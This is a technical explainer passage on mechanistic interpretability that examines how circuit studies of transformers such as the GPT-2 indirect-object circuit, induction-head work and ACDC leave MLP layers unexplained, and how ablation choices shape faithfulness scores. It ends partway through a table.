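# MLP layers as the unexplained part of attention-head circuits in transformers

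## Why circuit analysis began with attention heads

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a trained neural network's weights and internal values to work out what computation it carries out. Circuit analysis is a branch of it that looks for the parts of the network that produce a single behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, those parts are mainly attention heads and MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers. The best-known early circuits in language models consist only of attention heads, although MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. This imbalance has a mathematical cause, which the researchers who established the focus on attention heads in 2021 openly acknowledged.

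### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The model first turns each token in the text into a vector using an embedding matrix, W_E. Each layer then adds more vectors to that one, and an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final sum into logits.

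The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all layers use to exchange information and that does no processing itself. A component reads from the stream by multiplying the vector there by a weight matrix, and writes to it by adding another vector. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

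An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. For each position, it computes an attention pattern A^h, which is a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, and then adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. The attention pattern determines where the head takes information from, while a single separate matrix, W_OV^h, determines what the head does with that information by mapping the vector at the source position to the vector that the head writes.

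An MLP layer acts on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by an input matrix W_I, which typically gives a vector four times as wide, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. It then multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O to return to the original width. A neuron is one entry of the wide vector after the nonlinear function has been applied.

The two-thirds figure follows from the sizes of these matrices. With a residual stream of width d, the attention heads in one layer use four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters, while the MLP layer uses two d × 4d matrices, or 8d². Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) give this count in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* and remark that much of the literature had nonetheless focused on attention. There are also far fewer heads than MLP neurons. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and circuit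 researchers often study, has 144 heads, whereas the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined has 65,536 neurons.

### What a circuit is and how researchers test one

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and neurons, and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and a path is one route through the graph from the input tokens to the output. This definition of a circuit has changed little since. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) adds that the subgraph should be sparse, and counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

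Wang and colleagues, for example, studied a task in which GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured success by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. The circuit they found for the task has 26 heads.

To test whether a component matters, a researcher ablates it by replacing its activation with something uninformative, then measures the change in the logit difference. The replacement may be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a different input, and the choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components depend on an earlier one's average output as a kind of constant. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept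 the grammar of the original but removed the clue to the right answer (which name occurs twice).

An ablation measures a component's total effect, including any changes it causes in later components. The direct effect is what the component contributes to a target without passing through other components. When the target is the output, one can estimate the direct effect by applying the unembedding to what the component writes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts and found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One might expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later components. But after one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late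 MLP layers, which lowered the favoured answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less. Because of such changes, a component with a large direct effect can have a small total effect.

Studies also differ in what they count as a "direct" effect. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen target while all other heads keep their original values. This method counts routes through MLP layers as direct, so a head's direct effect in their results may include MLP layers' processing of the head's output.

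Two further measures apply to a circuit as a whole. In the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave to it, faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is a score such as the average logit difference, M the full model, C the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with every node ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 2.9. Faithfulness is then 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.8. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. If the remainder scores 0.8, completeness is 0.3 / 3.0, or 0.1. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so that with this second measure a low number is good.

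Wang and colleagues used older versions of the faithfulness and completeness tests. Their circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, without the correction for the fully ablated model. Their completeness test is stricter, because removing any subset of the circuit should leave the circuit and the full model with similar scores. There are too many subsets to try them all, so they sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the model's whole logit difference, which shows that the circuit, though faithful, missed parts that the model can fall back on.

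A faithfulness score covers only the components that a study was willing to ablate. Wang and colleagues ablated heads and left every MLP layer running. Marks and colleagues started their ablations at layer 2, because components in the earliest layers tend to handle particular tokens and the test sentences contained different ones. In both cases, the components left running contribute to the score, but the score doesn't show how much.

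### Path expansion in a model without MLP layers

Ablation shows that a head matters, but Elhage and colleagues wanted to work out what a head does from its weights. They found that they could do this almost completely in small attention-only models. Their derivation omits biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling step before each layer), simplifications they regarded as superficial.

The simplest transformer has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from the product W_U W_E. This product is a table with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. At best, the model can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

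Now add one layer of attention heads. The model becomes a product of three factors, one each for unembedding, attention and embedding:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

In this notation the matrix to the left of ⊗ mixes token positions, and the matrix to the right acts on the vector at each position. Id is the identity, which leaves things as they are; in the middle factor it stands for the residual stream passing by the heads unchanged. Multiplying out gives

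T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path. The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which gives the same table as the model without layers. Every other term is a path through one head.

The remaining obstacle is that the attention pattern also depends on the tokens, through a nonlinear function, the softmax. Elhage and colleagues address this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so researchers can study each head's term separately.

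W_U W_OV^h W_E is again a table over tokens. For each token the head might attend to, it shows how much the head raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. A second table, W_E^T W_QK^h W_E, uses W_QK^h, which combines the two matrices from which the head computes its attention. This table gives the score, before the softmax, for attending from any present token to any earlier one, and so accounts for the attention pattern. Together, the tables describe patterns called skip-trigrams. For example, if "keep" occurs earlier and the present token is "in", the head raises the logit of "mind".

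Researchers can also predict mistakes from these tables. The first table relates the earlier token to the next one, and the second relates the earlier token to the present one, but neither relates all three. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues report that such errors are common in the weights of their one-layer models.

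With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers have to search for the largest entries or summarise the table. By one such summary, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copy, meaning that attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to understanding a giant linear regression, which has no hidden algorithm but is too large for anyone to keep in mind all at once.

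With a second attention layer, the expansion gains terms that run through two heads in succession, and the second layer's attention patterns depend on what heads in the first have written. This analysis revealed induction heads. A head in the first layer writes into each position which token came just before it. A head in the second layer uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the present token, attends to the token that followed it, and predicts that the same token will come next. A bug in the analysis code had hidden some of the connections between heads in the two-layer model, but the later correction did not overturn the induction mechanism.

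### Where the expansion stops

An MLP layer computes W_O f(W_I x), where x is the residual vector and f is a nonlinear function. Both x and W_I x are sums of contributions from different paths, so path expansion works up to a neuron's input. It fails after that because applying f to a sum is not the same as applying f to each term and adding the results.

For example, the nonlinear function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose one path contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −3. Separately, they would produce outputs of 2 and 0, but together they produce an input of −1 and an output of 0. The first path's contribution depends on the second, so neither has a fixed term of its own in the sum. The models in question use GeLU, a smoother function, which has the same consequence.

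Recording values from a first run helps less with MLP layers than with attention. In a head, the nonlinear step only sets the weights, and the content that the head moves passes through linear maps, whereas in an MLP layer the content itself goes through the nonlinear step. Elhage and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot linearise through MLP layers as they can through attention. They thought the likely way forward was to follow earlier work on vision models and find out what each neuron represents, how the network computes it, and how later parts use it.

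### What the 2021 paper said about leaving MLP layers out

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for studying attention alone. First, attention heads raised problems that had not come up in earlier circuit work on vision models, and isolating the heads allowed a cleaner treatment. Second, the researchers had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", which they called a major weakness of their work.

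The researchers had expected neurons to be easier to interpret. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage a network to give single neurons distinct meanings, and a layer has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. But they struggled to form hypotheses about what most neurons did. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way into the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

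Elhage and colleagues also estimated how much of a transformer they could explain without accounting for MLP layers. MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters, and they judged the share they could explain to be less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLP layers. A head in a later layer reads a stream to which MLP layers have already added their output, and no table over tokens is available for that part of its input. These fractions count parameters, however, and a particular behaviour may depend on MLP layers much more or much less than the fractions suggest. Elhage and colleagues did find circuits in ordinary transformers that involve only heads and embeddings, and they based their hope of applying the method to large models on those circuits.

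Olsson, Elhage and colleagues next studied whether induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict later tokens better than early ones (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They wrote that having many layers, or any MLP layers, makes circuitry much harder to pin down mathematically, so they identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random text instead of by their weights. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLP layers, and medium and only correlational in large models.

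In a February 2023 comment on the 2021 paper's page, Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, still called the lack of traction on MLP layers its biggest weakness. He and his co-authors had suspected that networks store more features than they have neurons, so that features must share neurons. By then, other researchers had published evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah also listed a few exceptions, including a single neuron for the word "an". Neuron-level accounts of behaviour now exist. For subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 MLP neurons with nearly ideal faithfulness and completeness.

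## What published circuits do with their MLPs

Circuit studies have handled MLP layers in four main ways. Some used a model without MLPs, some left the MLPs active without analysing them, some treated each MLP layer as a single node in the graph, and some gave a layer a general role, such as memory or an extension of the embedding. The scope of a faithfulness score depends on this choice, which a paper may mention only briefly. Readers can look for it in the definition of the graph's nodes, the description of the ablations and the list of limitations.

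### Models without MLP layers

In an attention-only model, a faithfulness test can cover nearly everything between the embedding and the unembedding. Once a researcher has ablated every head outside the circuit, there are no MLP layers that could still contribute to the behavior. The two-layer models in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads are attention-only.

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied a four-layer model with no MLPs and found a circuit for completing docstrings, the blocks of text that describe a Python function and its arguments. In one example, a function takes the arguments "files", "obj", "state", "size", "shape" and "option", and the docstring has already described "state" and "size". The model should name "shape" next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reuses this circuit as a test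 case and describes it as 37 edges between the inputs, the attention heads and the output.

A mechanism found in such a model may not carry over to other transformers, even for the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues found signs that GPT-2 has a second way of building induction heads. In this second way, an earlier head copies the position of a token's previous occurrence, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The models in their study could not do this, because they add no positional information to the residual stream.

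Researchers still use two-layer transformers for this work. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the parameter space, and found that three of those dimensions account for how an induction head emerges. Their theory covers a minimal version of the task and a modified architecture, so the result may not apply to an ordinary transformer.

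### What MLP layers do to the evidence on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, some with MLP layers and some without, and carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's prediction error on the 500th token of a text and its error on the 50th. Besides the claim that induction heads account for most of this learning, they rated their evidence for a weaker one, that the heads contribute some of it:

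| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The two columns for small models show most clearly what MLP layers change, because the large models also differ in size and the researchers had no head ablations for their full-scale models.

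The rating for the stronger claim drops because ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from heads. When there are MLP layers, some of it may come from interactions between them and the heads, which ablating a head also disrupts. Suppose a neuron improves a prediction by one unit, but only when two heads have both written to its input. Ablating either head removes the whole unit, so the effects of the two ablations add up to two units, even though the neuron contributed only one.

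Another experiment, by Olsson and colleagues, changed the architecture instead of using ablation. A head compares a vector at the current position with a vector, called a key, at each position it could attend to, and this comparison determines where it attends. The experiment let each key mix in the key of the token before it, so that a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lack. This is good evidence that induction heads are the minimum a model needs for in-context learning, but larger models may also use other mechanisms.

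One of the heads they describe is in layer 7 of 40 in a 13-billion-parameter model. When a sentence is given in several languages, this head attends to the words that should come next in translation. But it does not always raise the logit of the right word directly, and the researchers guess that later layers process its output further. They had no strong framework for understanding large models with MLP layers, so they could describe only the attention pattern in this translation mechanism.

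### MLP layers left running: the indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small best shows what happens when researchers leave MLP layers on. The task is to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object and John the subject. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates, using names, places and objects that are each one token long. GPT-2 small scores the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of cases and gives it an average probability of 49%.

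A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The researchers worked backwards from the output to find the heads that carry out these steps. The description below follows the order of the computation.

1. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
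2. Four induction heads supply a similar signal by another route. Two previous token heads record, at the word after the first "John", which name came before it, and the induction heads use this record to find that word.
3. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal to the final position.
4. The signal steers three name mover heads away from "John". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

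Two more classes, negative and backup name mover heads, bring the total to 26 heads in seven classes. The two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. The eight backup name mover heads take over when the ordinary name movers are missing, so ablating all three name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues also separated two parts of the S-inhibition signal: where the first "John" stands, and which name it is. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both parts were wrong. The resulting logit difference was close to

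2.31 × position + 0.99 × token,

where each variable is 1 if that part of the signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and "token" is 0 if the name is a random one. Position therefore matters more than the name. Inverting both gives about −3.3 by this formula and −3.16 by measurement, which means that the model now favours "John".

If the model works by discarding repeated names, as this account holds, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while with a similar sentence about John the share was 0.4%. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting duplicates, although the researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

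#### What the 87% covers

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so their 87% faithfulness figure measures the performance of 26 heads together with all 12 MLP layers. By the usual count, those MLP layers have about eleven times as many parameters as the heads.

The figure is also a poor guide to which circuits are better. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the circuit that included them fell 0.46 short. Only the completeness tests showed that the simpler circuit was the worse account of the model.

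An arrow in the circuit diagram can include routes through MLP layers, because path patching counts those routes as direct. Counting from 0, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. A signal between them can pass through one or more MLP layers, and the diagram does not show whether those layers change it.

The researchers concentrated on attention because the task requires moving information between token positions, which only heads can do. In an appendix, they also knocked out the MLP layers one at a time. Removing the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, and removing any other single layer had little effect. But removing all eleven later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

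Knocking out single layers is therefore weak evidence that MLP layers are unimportant, because they may share the work or compensate for one another, as the name movers and their backups do. The joint knockout shows that the model needs the later MLP layers for this task, but not what they do. They might compute part of the answer or only put the names into a form that later heads can use, and replacing their outputs with averages would disrupt either function.

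Wang and colleagues list the effect of MLP layers among the things they do not understand and leave closer study to future work. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author, later wrote that the MLP layers acted as black boxes in all the experiments. Later tests that also restricted the paths between components preserved much less of the logit difference.

Conmy and colleagues note that Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) also kept the MLP layers in every network they pruned, removing the attention heads they ranked least important. Such a ranking doesn't show how important heads are compared with MLP layers.

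### Each MLP layer as a single node

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The user chooses what counts as a node. For GPT-2 small, the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP layers, which gave about 32,000 edges. ACDC works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries removing the incoming edges one by one, replacing what each carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, for example one with three unrelated names. If this moves the model's output distribution further from the original by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays out.

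Unlike the original IOI test, this procedure ablates connections to and from MLP layers, so its score covers them. But it keeps or removes all the neurons in a layer together. An MLP layer's presence in the resulting circuit shows that relevant information passes through the layer, but does not explain what the layer does to that information.

An MLP layer that ACDC leaves out may still be necessary. If the layer writes the same vector on the normal and the corrupted prompt, swapping one for the other changes nothing, and ACDC removes the layer's edges even if later components depend on that vector. Which components ACDC keeps also depends on its threshold. In the main IOI run, it found nine of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had reported, and no others. At a much lower threshold, it kept 443 edges and included many heads they had not reported. The overview *Mechanistic Interpretability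 for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says ACDC rediscovered the complete IOI circuit.

Conmy and colleagues needed a reference list of correct edges to score ACDC and its rivals. Since the IOI study had not analysed MLP layers, they added every connection between the MLP layers and the circuit's heads, inputs and outputs, for a total of 1,041 edges. On 50 sentences from one template, this reference circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. They included the MLP connections by convention, without testing whether each was needed, so an algorithm that correctly dropped an unnecessary one would score lower. The researchers acknowledge that their reference circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones.

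#### The Chinchilla study

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, also treated MLP layers as whole nodes, but in a far larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. They studied how Chinchilla, given a multiple-choice question, gets from the text of the right answer to its letter. On MMLU, a benchmark of such questions across many subjects, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about what guessing would give.

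The researchers estimated each component's direct effect on the logit of the correct letter. 45 nodes (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. When the researchers inserted these nodes' activations from one question into a run on another, the model's output largely followed the first question. The 45 nodes therefore carry most of the information about the answer near the end of the computation, but the test does not show how earlier components produced that information.

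The study explains the heads in much more detail than the MLP layers. The most important heads, called correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The researchers reduced the vectors that determine this attention to three dimensions without hurting performance on these questions, and described the heads in a few lines of pseudocode. The reduced version only partly worked when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

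The researchers report how much each of the 13 MLP layers adds to each letter. Most layers contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are correct, and contribute little or do harm when another is. The researchers warn that these per-layer totals hide which neurons are active and how many there are. They say they counted each layer as one node only because they had not investigated MLP layers more deeply, and they recommend that future work use neurons or groups of neurons instead.

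The explanation of the heads also depends on this unexplained part. A correct letter head copies information about a letter's identity from that letter's position. In an appendix, Lieberum and colleagues show that many MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, build up that information, and that different heads use different contributions. The pseudocode reduces this to a single instruction to get the tokens from the residual stream, so it omits how the MLP layers make the letters available for copying.

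### MLP layers described as memory or as part of the embedding

Some accounts give MLP layers a role without tracing how they perform it. Conmy and colleagues, summarising the work of Geva and colleagues, write that MLP layers can be modelled as memory that represents certain properties of the input. Calling a layer memory suggests that it adds stored information to the circuit, but a full explanation would also identify which inputs activate which neurons and what those neurons write. The label also fits poorly where researchers assign a calculation to MLP layers, as Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) do for a task in which GPT-2 small must choose a later year.

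Researchers sometimes treat the first MLP layer as part of the embedding. Wang and colleagues did this in effect when they tested whether name mover heads copy names. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied the head's W_OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This held in over 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The result is good evidence that the heads copy names when given the representation that the first MLP layer helps produce.

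The first MLP's input includes the output of the attention heads in the same layer as well as the token itself. Two of the IOI circuit's three duplicate token heads are in that layer, so at the second "John" the MLP's input already contains a signal about the repetition. Using the MLP's output as a starting point is convenient, but treating the MLP as a larger embedding leaves out whatever it does with that signal.

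### Questions to ask of a circuit

- Does the model have MLP layers? If not, has anyone found the same mechanism in a model that does?
- Which components did the researchers ablate to measure faithfulness, and which did they leave running?
- Can an arrow between two heads include processing by MLP layers?
- Did anyone ablate the MLP layers together, as well as one at a time?
- What did the replacement activations preserve, and could a "removed" MLP layer still have supplied something the model needs?
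- If a whole MLP layer is a node, what does it do to its input, and which neurons do it?
- If the authors call a layer "memory" or "part of the embedding", what result would have proved them wrong?
- If a later study uses the circuit as a reference, did experiments or a convention decide which MLP connections belong to it?

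## Measuring how much behaviour passes through the MLPs

When a circuit names only attention heads, the "unexplained share" left to the MLP layers can mean three different quantities. One is the share of the model's parameters in those layers. Another is the score lost when a researcher ablates them. A third is the score lost when only the named paths between heads may carry information about the task. The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small gives a different figure for each:

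| Quantity | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parameters in MLP layers | About 67% without the embeddings, 46% with them | Whether the task uses those parameters |
| Score lost on ablating all MLP layers after the first | About 130% | Whether the layers compute part of the answer or supply something constant that later heads need |
| Score lost when the named heads can only pass information to each other directly | About 78% | Which of the blocked paths mattered |

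The parameter share is the same for every task the model performs. The ablation figure comes from the logit difference falling from 3.56 to −1.1, a loss of 4.66. This loss is larger than the original difference, so it can't be a share of it. Ablating the heads could also destroy most of the score, so the losses from heads and MLP layers need not add up to 100%. The last figure comes from a test by Alexandre Variengien, described below.

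### Ablating whole layers

To measure the total effect of each MLP layer:

1. Choose task sentences, a score such as the logit difference, and a reference set of similar sentences that lack the clue to the answer.
2. Run the model on both sets and store every MLP layer's output at every token position.
3. Run the task sentences again with one layer's output replaced by zeros, by its average over the reference set, or by its output on a single reference sentence (resample ablation). Let all later layers recompute. The change in score is the layer's total effect.
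4. Repeat this for each layer, then ablate groups of layers together. Treat the first layer separately, since ablating it alone ruins GPT-2's performance on this task.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with another kind of replacement.

Average and resampled values have to come from sentences that line up token by token. Wang and colleagues averaged only over sentences from the same template, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a noun in another. An average over the task sentences, which all repeat a name, would still have carried the information that a name is repeated, so a component that passes on this information would have looked unimportant.

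The kind of replacement determines what counts as part of the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and the model fails, whereas resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and nothing changes. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

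ACDC can drop an MLP layer that the model needs. If zeroing a layer's output lowers the score a lot but replacing it with its average lowers the score only a little, the layer probably supplies a constant that later components depend on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two other methods: replacing an activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss, and adding random noise to the input embeddings.

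### Separating direct from total effects

Researchers measure a layer's direct effect on the logits by replacing its output while holding every other component's output at its original value. McGrath and colleagues also fix the scale of the final normalisation step, so each logit is a sum of contributions from the components. The total change in a logit after an ablation is then the sum of the changes in the contributions of the ablated layer, later attention heads and later MLP layers. Recording these changes separately shows whether later MLP layers respond to the ablation.

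An MLP layer can matter even if its direct effect is small. For example, an MLP layer that processes "Mary" at Mary's position has no direct effect on the prediction at the end of the sentence, because only an attention head can move its output there. Papers also label these effects differently. In their appendix on MLP layers, Wang and colleagues call the result of a knockout an indirect effect, but it is a total effect by McGrath and colleagues' definitions.

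Path patching measures what passes from one head to another. The version that Wang and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Run the model on a task sentence and on a sentence with other names, and store all activations.
2. Run the task sentence again, taking the sending head's output from the other sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLP layers recompute. Record the input that reaches the receiving head.
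3. Run the task sentence once more, give the receiving head the recorded input and let everything after it recompute. The change in score measures the connection between the two heads.

Repeating step 2 with the MLP layers also held at their original outputs isolates their part in this result, because the sender's changed output then reaches the receiver only through the residual stream. If the logit difference falls by 1.2 when the MLP layers recompute and by 0.5 when they stay fixed, the remaining 0.7 depends on MLP layers between the two heads. If the fall is larger with the MLP layers fixed, they normally weaken the signal. The two parts are only approximately additive, because the receiving head and later layers contain nonlinear steps.

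### Variengien's path-restricted tests

Path patching changes one connection at a time. A stricter test blocks every path except those that the circuit diagram allows. Variengien did this with causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. Causal scrubbing gives each path its own copy of the components on it, so the same head can receive true information along one path and replaced information along another. Miller and colleagues note that the full method is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

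To apply such a test to a circuit of heads:

1. For each named head, list where its queries, keys and values may get their information, and at which token positions. (A head compares queries with keys to decide where to attend, and copies values.)
2. Pair each task sentence with one from the same template that has random names.
3. Work backwards from the output. Compute the components on allowed paths from the task sentence, and give everything else its activations from the paired sentence.
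4. Run the test once with the MLP layers between named heads on allowed paths, and once with those MLP layers also taking their activations from the paired sentence.
5. Compare both scores with the full model's score on the same sentences.

Variengien's open-MLP test allowed every MLP layer on every path of the circuit. Only heads in the circuit received true information, and only at the positions and inputs shown in the diagram. This matches the original study's claim, since that study had left all MLP layers running. The logit difference was 1.854 ± 2.127, or 50 ± 57% of the original.

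His direct-path test let the circuit's heads pass information to each other only directly, without MLP layers in between. The keys and values of the name mover heads could still use the first MLP layer's output at the positions of "Mary" and the first "John". All heads and MLP layers, including those outside the circuit, could also feed certain inputs at the circuit's edges:

- the queries of the S-inhibition heads at the end of the sentence
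- the queries of the duplicate token and induction heads at the second "John"
- the keys and values of the duplicate token heads at "Mary" and the first "John"
- the values of the previous token heads at the same two positions.

The logit difference fell to 0.831, or 22% ± 64 of the original.

The drop from 50% to 22% doesn't isolate the contribution of the MLP layers between heads, because the direct-path test blocked those layers but also opened paths into the circuit that the open-MLP test had kept closed. The MLP layers contributed more than 28 percentage points if the added paths helped, and less if those paths interfered. A cleaner experiment would block the MLP layers and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged.

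#### What the spread means

The figures after "±" are standard deviations across examples, not margins of error for the average. With 100 examples, the standard error of each average is about 6 percentage points, so the gap between 50% and 22% is unlikely to be due to chance. But results for individual sentences vary widely. If they followed a bell curve, the model would rank the wrong name higher in about a fifth of sentences in the open-MLP test and in over a third in the direct-path test. In the intact model, the standard deviation was only about 30% of the average.

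One of the published spreads appears to be wrong. Variengien gave ±2.127 for both tests, but listed the spreads as 57% and 64% of the original logit difference. That difference must be about 3.7 on these sentences, since 1.854 is 50% of it. 57% of 3.7 is about 2.1, which fits the open-MLP test, but 64% is about 2.4. He most likely repeated the first number by mistake. The averages are consistent, as 0.831 is 22% of 3.7.

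#### Why the numbers are hard to interpret

Variengien wrote that he didn't really know how to interpret the results. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths with no short description also matter. He didn't know what caused the large spread, but suspected that different names activate different structures inside the model.

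He gave two reasons why even the open-MLP result was so far below the original 87%. First, replacing an activation with its value on another sentence does more damage here than replacing it with an average. Second, the original test restricted heads rather than paths, so a name mover head could still receive correct information from the induction heads along connections that the diagram omits. He thought the explanation was worse than the 87% had suggested, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

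That seems a fair reading for the heads. The direct-path result is evidence that direct connections between the named heads carry less than half of the logit difference, but it doesn't show that MLP layers compute the rest. The loss may even be an underestimate. If the paired sentences keep the two names in the same order, the blocked paths still carry the correct position of the repeated name, which is the stronger of the two signals that the S-inhibition heads use.

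### Ablation creates states the model never meets

Replacing part of a model's activations can produce a combination that no text would produce, and later components may respond to it in odd ways. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such a response in the final normalisation step, which many circuit studies treat as a technicality. It divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. The change in the right token's logit is

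(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the component's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the component contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the component then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the ablation appears to remove less than half of what the component contributed. A logit difference is distorted less, because the scaling applies to the difference between the two logits rather than to either full logit. With a logit difference of 3.56, the same ratio adds back only 0.07.

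Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that across many layers the normalisation step makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, but call the figure a rough guide. They ablated single heads, and ablating a whole MLP layer may change the length of the vector more.

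This problem is easiest to see in the last layer. If ablating a component there lowers the logit by less than the component's direct effect, only normalisation can account for the difference. Zero-ablating a head that contributed positively to the correct token's logit sometimes even raised that logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor at its original value, or patching paths instead of whole components.

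Ablation can also make a circuit look better than the model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on sentences that repeat "Mary" as well as "John":

| Sentences | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
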